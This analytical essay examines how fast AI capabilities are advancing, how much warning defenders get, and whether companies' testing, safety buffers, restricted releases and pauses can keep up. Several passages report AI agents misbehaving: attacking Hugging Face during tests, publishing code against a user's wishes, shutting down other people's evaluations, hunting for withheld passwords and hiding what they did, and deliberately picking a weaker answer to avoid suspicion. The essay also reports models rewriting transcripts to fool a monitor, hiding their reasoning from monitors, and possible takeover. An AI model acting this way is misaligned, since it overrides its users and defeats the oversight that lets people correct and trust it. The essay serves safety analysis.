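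Both companies' results could be right. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in a company's other spending.

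The studies also use different starting points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, which it attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If progress sped up when these models arrived in late 2024, a study that uses the period after their arrival as its baseline will show less acceleration than one whose baseline starts earlier in 2024, as METR's does.

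OpenAI's agents became much more useful during the year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that their success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by task. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports.

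This help has not raised the overall pace much, perhaps partly because people still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the ideas they considered central to GPT-6 Astra. Some of them said they had developed ideas for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. If models start to supply important ideas regularly, the pace could rise more than it has so far.

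For a margin of 12 months and a jump of 7, the estimates give these results.

| Estimate of the pace | Pace | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | 1 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's index compared with Epoch AI's trend | 1.17 | 4.3 months |
| METR, other developers included | 1.4 | 3.6 months |
| METR, Anthropic alone | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 2.6 months (1.8 to 3.3) |
| METR, range across analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.7 to 4.5 months |

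The uncertainty about the margin matters more here than the disagreement over pace. A margin of 24 months instead of 12 would leave almost 9 months even at a pace of 1.9, which is more than any estimate in the table.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

That autumn, several prominent researchers warned that very little time might be left. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, as writing that the "intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", meaning a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

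In lectures that month, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast as they could (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thinks the attack on Hugging Face developed much as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over. Those are large exceptions because they concern what the agents were inclined to do, not only what they could do. He also expects that companies and governments would probably notice too late that they were losing control, which would leave little or no warning.

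According to Mother Jones, most people who worry about AI takeover think such risks are more likely a few years away, and few of them fear a disaster within six months. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by then at somewhat under half. He adds that a plan is bad if it works only if superintelligence arrives in 2027, or only if it arrives later.

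Naam objects that test scores exaggerate what models can do in real research. From the companies' data, he estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from the index would be 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. This is good evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers. But Naam's task lengths would be much longer at a lower success rate, since OpenAI's agents succeed almost half the time on tasks of two to four hours. An attacker who can try again unnoticed may not need a higher success rate.

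In September, Naam also argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple version of such a loop, each improvement in AI leads to another that is r times as large. If r is below 1, the improvements add up to 1 / (1 − r) times the first one. If r is between 0.1 and 0.2, the loop adds only 11 to 25 percent to the first improvement, but if r reaches 1, the improvements continue without shrinking. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be wrong too.

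We can't tell from METR's result whether r is near 1. AI could double the pace of research once and then help no further, or the faster research could produce models that speed it up again. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding because its understanding changed several times during the assessment. The evidence justifies preparing for less warning than people expected a year ago, but it does not support a specific forecast of disaster within six months. Such a disaster would also require that the gains carry over from well-defined tests to real attacks and that people or models attempt one.

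### How quickly others get the capability

A dangerous capability usually appears first in one company's model, and most criminals can't use it until it spreads. The time it takes to spread adds to the warning. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about 4 months behind the best models on average. The UK AI Security Institute puts the lag at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, people can run it without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

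In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at CSET, proposed the term *adaptation buffer* for the period between the first appearance of a capability in a leading model and its wide availability. The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so she doubts that governments can keep capabilities from spreading for long and wants them to use the buffer to prepare. If a leading model becomes good at designing dangerous pathogens, for example, a government could use that time to get DNA sellers to tighten their checks.

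A jump can lengthen the buffer. Suppose the leading model has a margin of 12 months and open-weight models are 4 months behind it, so their margin is 16. The leading developer then makes a 7-month jump. At the old pace, its models will reach the threshold in 5 months, while open-weight models will still need 16 if their developers can't copy the advance. The buffer would then grow from 4 months to 11. If they copy it and return to their usual lag of 4 months, their models will reach the threshold after 9 months, and defenders will have 7 months less than they would have had without the jump.

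If everyone speeds up together, the buffer shrinks. At 1.9 times the old pace, the leading models would cover their remaining 5 months of progress in about 2.6 months, and open-weight models would cover their 16 months in about 8.4. The buffer would be 5.8 months instead of 11.

Secrecy can use up the buffer before defenders know it has started. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months and says nothing about what it can do, a four-month buffer gives everyone else one month to prepare. Theft could end the buffer at once. Christiano worries that leading companies' security is too weak to prevent the theft of very powerful models, so he doubts that delaying a release would gain much time.

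The buffer created by the lag of open-weight models doesn't protect anyone from harm that a developer's own models cause. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's tests, so the lag was irrelevant. The buffer is also short compared with the time many responses take. A new defence that needed the same kind of approvals and training as medical AI would arrive years after the buffer had ended.

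### Measuring the warning

To find out whether warning times are growing or shrinking, researchers could record five dates for each dangerous capability: when a test first showed a sign of it, when the developer told outsiders, when an open-weight model matched it, when it first caused serious harm, and when a working defence was in place. If a sign appeared in January, the developer announced it in April, open-weight models matched the capability in September and the defence was ready in November, the defence would have come two months too late for those models. If the developer had announced the sign in January and the defenders had taken the same seven months, the defence would have been ready in August, a month before open-weight models caught up.

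Measurements of the pace would have to include unreleased models from several companies. OpenAI has proposed that companies share their pretraining loss for this purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but notes that the measure omits everything a model gains after pretraining. By this measure, OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they became far more capable. The loss also depends on which text a company uses and how it splits that text into tokens. As Yudkowsky comments there, nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

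Repeating OpenAI's measurements on a fixed set of real research tasks would also help, because its staff now choose harder or easier tasks as models change. If success on the fixed set kept rising while the overall pace stayed near 1.2, something other than the agents' skill would probably be limiting progress. If both rose together over several generations of models, that would suggest that research was speeding itself up and that past warning times would not reliably predict future ones.

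The fourth premise would look stronger if the time between the first sign and the first open-weight match kept falling, say from 8 months to 5 and then to 3, while defences still took a year to prepare. It would look weaker if companies disclosed signs earlier and defenders were ready before the capability spread, especially after a large jump. A long period without serious harm wouldn't be enough on its own to weaken the premise, because defenders might have acted in time or nobody might have tried to cause harm.

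## Whether testing and safeguards can keep up with a surprise

Defences are more likely to be ready in time if developers notice a dangerous capability while it is still weak. The leading companies have written policies for this. A company names a harm threshold, such as the ability to help a beginner make a known biological weapon, and sets a warning level below it. The gap between the two is the *safety buffer*. The company tests its models against the warning level during training, and again at fixed steps of compute or time. If a model reaches that level, the company limits its use or stops training it until safeguards are ready.

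### How wide a buffer has to be

In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test and keeps improving until the next. The company then has to interpret the results and build safeguards, and its models may go on improving in the meantime. Measured in months of progress at the earlier pace,

buffer ≥ pace × (testing interval + analysis time + response time) + jump + underestimate

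where the underestimate is how far the tests place the model below its true level. Suppose a company tests every 3 months, takes 1 month to interpret the results and needs 4 months to build safeguards. At the old pace, with no jump and perfect tests, it needs a buffer of 8 months. At 1.9 times the old pace and with a 7-month jump, it needs about 22. If it stops training while it builds the safeguards, it needs only about 15.

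All this assumes that the company knows where the harm threshold is. Anthropic writes that it is hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview crosses its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, so it applies strong safeguards. When nobody can measure the buffer, it is safer to act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

### The companies' policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through several versions since September 2023. The first required tests at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. It set the warning level a sixfold increase below the threshold, so the effective compute of a model just under the warning level could grow fourfold before the next test without the model reaching the threshold.

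If effective compute grows fivefold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about 13 months. If better methods raise that growth to fifteenfold, the buffer lasts about 8 months, and a jump like Mythos Preview's on security tests would use up almost all of the buffer. Tests during training can catch some jumps partway, because a very large training run passes several fourfold steps before it ends. But they can't catch gains from better tools after training, so the policy also required tests at fixed times.

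| Policy | When to test | Buffer | If safeguards aren't ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every 3 months | Sixfold effective compute | Pause |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | After a fourfold increase, or 6 months of other improvements | Informal forecasts, no fixed size | Pause |
| Anthropic 3.0 (2026) | Regular risk reports, with an update for any significantly more capable model | No fixed size | No promise to pause |
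| OpenAI (2025) | No fixed step | The gap between "High" and "Critical" | At High, no release; at Critical, limits on development too |

Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it also turned some safeguards, including a demanding standard of protection against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had in place. In return, it now publishes risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. According to Anthropic's policy page, an April update lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of the risk reports.

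The company's main reason was competition. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive questions whether it makes sense for one company to bind itself while its rivals race ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable, though he respects the company for admitting this openly. Critics also dispute whether the old promise always depended on what other companies did. A commenter in the discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that anyone reading the earlier text would have taken it as unconditional.

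Both sides can cite Mythos Preview. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February, the day the company gave its staff the first version of the model. Anthropic later withheld the model from general release, though it notes that the policy did not require this. Nor does the policy require Anthropic to be as cautious with future models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still ties duties to thresholds. The first version, from 2023, called for tests each time effective compute doubled. The 2025 version has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. In August it said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it designated the model Critical. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme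 caution’ with pace of AI* reports that OpenAI then chose a limited release.

High came about seven months before Critical, slightly less than the eight months in the example with no jump and far less than the 22 months in the example with a large jump. OpenAI acted before it was certain, as a buffer is meant to allow, but its agents had already attacked Hugging Face during a test in July.

### How tests miss a capability

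Tests can greatly underestimate a model's capabilities. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a piece of software run faster. The company treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to 8 hours of skilled human work, and a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours. It reports that Opus 4.6 fell short of the 8-hour mark with standard tools, at 190-fold, but passed the 40-hour mark with experimental ones, at 427-fold. Anthropic also found a bug that had limited some models to processing 200,000 tokens of text at once, although they could handle a million.

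A test also stops being useful once it is too easy. Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks to show that its models could not yet dramatically speed up AI development, but Mythos Preview did too well on them for that. The company relied instead on its staff's experience, including a survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to within three months if people built better tools around it. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below its threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

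Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Researchers examining Mythos Preview's internal activity found signs that it suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main set of behaviour tests. They then suppressed those signals and ran tests again. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. This is some evidence that the model would not behave much worse if it didn't suspect a test, though the researchers did not suppress the signals in their most realistic tests.

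Deliberate underperformance would be worse, because it would make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview once had several answers to a research task that looked too good, and chose a lower-scoring one to avoid suspicion. Anthropic thinks this kind of behaviour is unlikely to have distorted its results much, but can't rule it out. Most of its tests of covert skills also did not involve fine-tuning the model, which could have brought out abilities that prompts alone did not.

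None of these corrections helps with an ability nobody has imagined. A developer can have many people try a model on many kinds of work and watch for unexpected abilities, but those people will be using the model before anyone knows what it can do.

### What came to light only in use

Mythos Preview shows how this can go wrong. Anthropic was worried enough to hold the model back from most internal work for 24 hours, which it had not done before. A team from several departments ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel, found no sign of consistent harmful goals, and recommended going ahead.

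The worst behaviour appeared afterwards. An early version published internal code against the user's wishes. Another, told to stop one evaluation, shut down similar evaluations that other people were running. Some looked for passwords that staff had deliberately withheld, and a few tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions. It admits it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to its staff.

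The review missed this for several reasons. Automated testers struggled to imitate the long working sessions in which the trouble occurred. The small group of testers tried fewer kinds of work than the whole company later did, and one day was only long enough to find blatant failures. Attempts to get round restrictions were also rare, appearing in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses, so a review of 1,000 responses would miss them at least nine times in ten.

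These incidents were mostly about propensity, but capability made them more serious. Mythos Preview seemed safer than Opus 4.6 in tests of its inclinations, but it was better at getting round obstacles, and people gave it harder work with less supervision. Anthropic therefore considers it both its best-behaved model so far and probably the one whose misbehaviour poses the greatest risk.

A model can pose risks before its public release. Inside a company, it may write important code, prepare training data for its successors and help with safety research. It could plant flaws in the code, distort the data or copy its own parameters to an outside computer. Anthropic judged the overall risk of such actions by one of its models to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. The public can't take precautions against a model it doesn't know about, and Anthropic's staff had used this model for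 six weeks before the company announced it.

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) conclude that testing before deployment is necessary but cannot be the main means of control. They want companies to widen access in stages, monitor models as they work and renew permission regularly. Anthropic's experience supports their view, since the company found the problems by monitoring internal use and then trained later versions to avoid them. But monitoring mainly helps with harm that people can stop or reverse. For example, it would help little to discover that a model had copied itself to a stranger's computer a week earlier.

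Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic took transcripts of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look innocent. The monitor still rated every transcript as a severe problem after one rewrite, but about 40 percent fell below that level after up to ten rounds of feedback. Anthropic considers ten rounds unrealistically harsh because it does not train models against the monitor. However, it found an error that had given the scoring program access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes. Such an error could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well rather than reasoning that shows what it is doing.

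### Restricting access

Anthropic's best-known response to Mythos Preview was to give it only to defenders. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, more than 40 organisations received access, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, to search their own code and open-source software for flaws. This limits scale by keeping the capability away from most potential attackers. It also helps with timing, because defenders can start repairs before attackers have a similar model.

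The cost is hard to estimate. Anthropic offered its partners free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also gave up sales, although Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for such dangers, said the company had never formally planned a general release. Organisations outside the programme lost the chance to check their own systems with the model.

Graham expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 18 months, but Axios reported at the same time that OpenAI was already finalising one, also for a small group of companies. The head start was useful for fixing particular flaws in widely used software, but probably too short for organisations that take years to replace old systems. In June, Anthropic (2026) released its next model in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of the model's capabilities. The Straits Times reported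 that the company still had not released Mythos to the public by September.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili object that people have paid too much attention to what criminals might ask the model to do, and too little to what it might do by itself when given a difficult goal. They also warn that unauthorised users could get access. Restricted release is still a good response to a jump in hacking skill, because wide access would have given that skill to many attackers at once, but it doesn't prevent accidents inside the developer's own network.

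### Pausing and pacing

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking skills and some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access.

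A pause stops a company's models from improving while people build safeguards, which can greatly reduce the buffer the company needs. Two weeks is enough time to repair a leaky test environment, but not to replace a hospital's old computers. The companies haven't published what their pauses cost them. Most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong, so they show that companies can stop, but not that testing leads them to stop in time.

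The usual objection to a pause is that rivals keep going. A pause by the leading company delays the industry from reaching a threshold only until another company catches up, and a pause by a follower may not change the date at all. Amodei tried to address this problem in September, when he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreements between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports his call for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".

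Agreements on pace would affect when new capabilities arrive at every company that joined. Embedded evaluators would also give more warning, because outsiders would hear of a dangerous capability sooner. Anthropic has committed to the evaluators, but the rest has required little of it so far. In the filing for its public share offering, the company stated that Amodei's call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports. Lawyers may have wanted that sentence whatever the company's plans are, but it is still Anthropic's formal statement to investors.

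### A limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more specific limit. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asks developers to agree on a level of pretraining loss that none of them will go below until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. He expresses the loss as *perplexity*:

perplexity = e^L

where L is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki gives L itself, which he calls log-perplexity. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, or from a perplexity of 2.7 to one of 2.5.

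According to Pachocki, strong skills in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and groundbreaking mathematical results appeared at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He thinks AI could make many discoveries about pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, faster than people improve their monitoring.

The proposal would mainly affect degree, because it would limit how far general ability could advance before safeguards caught up. It has an advantage over ordinary tests when the danger is a surprise, because developers wouldn't need to guess which ability would appear. They can predict the loss of a planned model quite well, so they could tell before starting a training run whether it would cross the limit. The only drawback for OpenAI so far has been showing competitors how far it has got. Companies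 that adopted a limit would also have to give up or postpone better models.

Critics doubt that perplexity tracks what matters. A company could stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its model much better at hacking. Pachocki accepts that weakness and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. Mowshowitz adds that the lower loss may not have caused the advance in mathematics, because everything else was improving at the same time. Google DeepMind researchers point out that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

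A given loss is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the lowest possible loss is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 percent of the loss that a model could still eliminate. If the lowest is 0.30, the same fall removes only 13 percent.

Microsoft has shown one way to compare scores between companies. It tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample, with the same tokens, and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to use the sample, and a score on one company's code may not predict skill in biology well.

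The largest gap is in the proposed agreement, which offers a useful measurement but, for now, no working limit. Pachocki suggests a better way of monitoring models' reasoning as an example of the progress companies should make before they cross the limit. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the question of whether rivals and developers of open-weight models would accept a cap.

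### What employees told Axios

Two days after Pachocki's essay, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed they could safely release their companies' most powerful internal models. Mills cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who told her that the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it. Some employees think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will put profit before safety.

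OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security, and might hold back again even if doing so hurt the company. Because Mills's sources are anonymous and the test results are secret, outsiders can't tell how typical their views are or how serious the failures were. But the accounts fit what both companies have published about earlier models, and the sources are among the few people who have seen the new ones.

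Some people propose keeping the most capable models inside the companies and selling only the models' output. This would limit exposure, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping models internal would also give outsiders less chance to find what the companies' own tests had missed.

### What would show that a buffer is wide enough

For each new model, a company could record how much of the buffer was left when the safeguards were ready. Suppose the buffer is 18 months. If 9, 7 and 8 months were left for three successive models, the buffer would look long enough. If 9, 5 and 1 were left, it would look too short for the next model, even though the safeguards had been ready in time for all three.

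We would learn much less from counting successes. After ten models without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. We would need 59 in a row to show that the rate was below 5 percent, and by then the models and the tests would be very different.

The record would have to include the score the company forecast for each model, the score its testers got, and the best score outsiders got over the next six months with better tools. The gap between the last two is how much the testers underestimated the model, and the company should plan for the largest gap it has seen, not the average. The record should also list every serious ability or behaviour that people first noticed during internal use or after release.

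Blind trials could show how often testers miss something they aren't looking for. Anthropic has run four exercises in which it audited models that researchers had trained to misbehave. An independent team could run similar trials for capabilities by training models in a dangerous skill, or a harmless substitute, without telling the testers which skill. If the testers found the skill in 19 of 20 models within their normal testing time, then finding no dangerous skill in another model would be stronger evidence that it had none. The trial would still cover only skills that somebody had thought of.

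If several companies kept such records, and the records showed a few months left each time, including for at least one jump as large as Mythos Preview's, the buffer would be wide enough for jumps like those seen so far. The buffer would have been too narrow if a model crossed a harm threshold before its safeguards were ready, even if nobody had yet misused the model.
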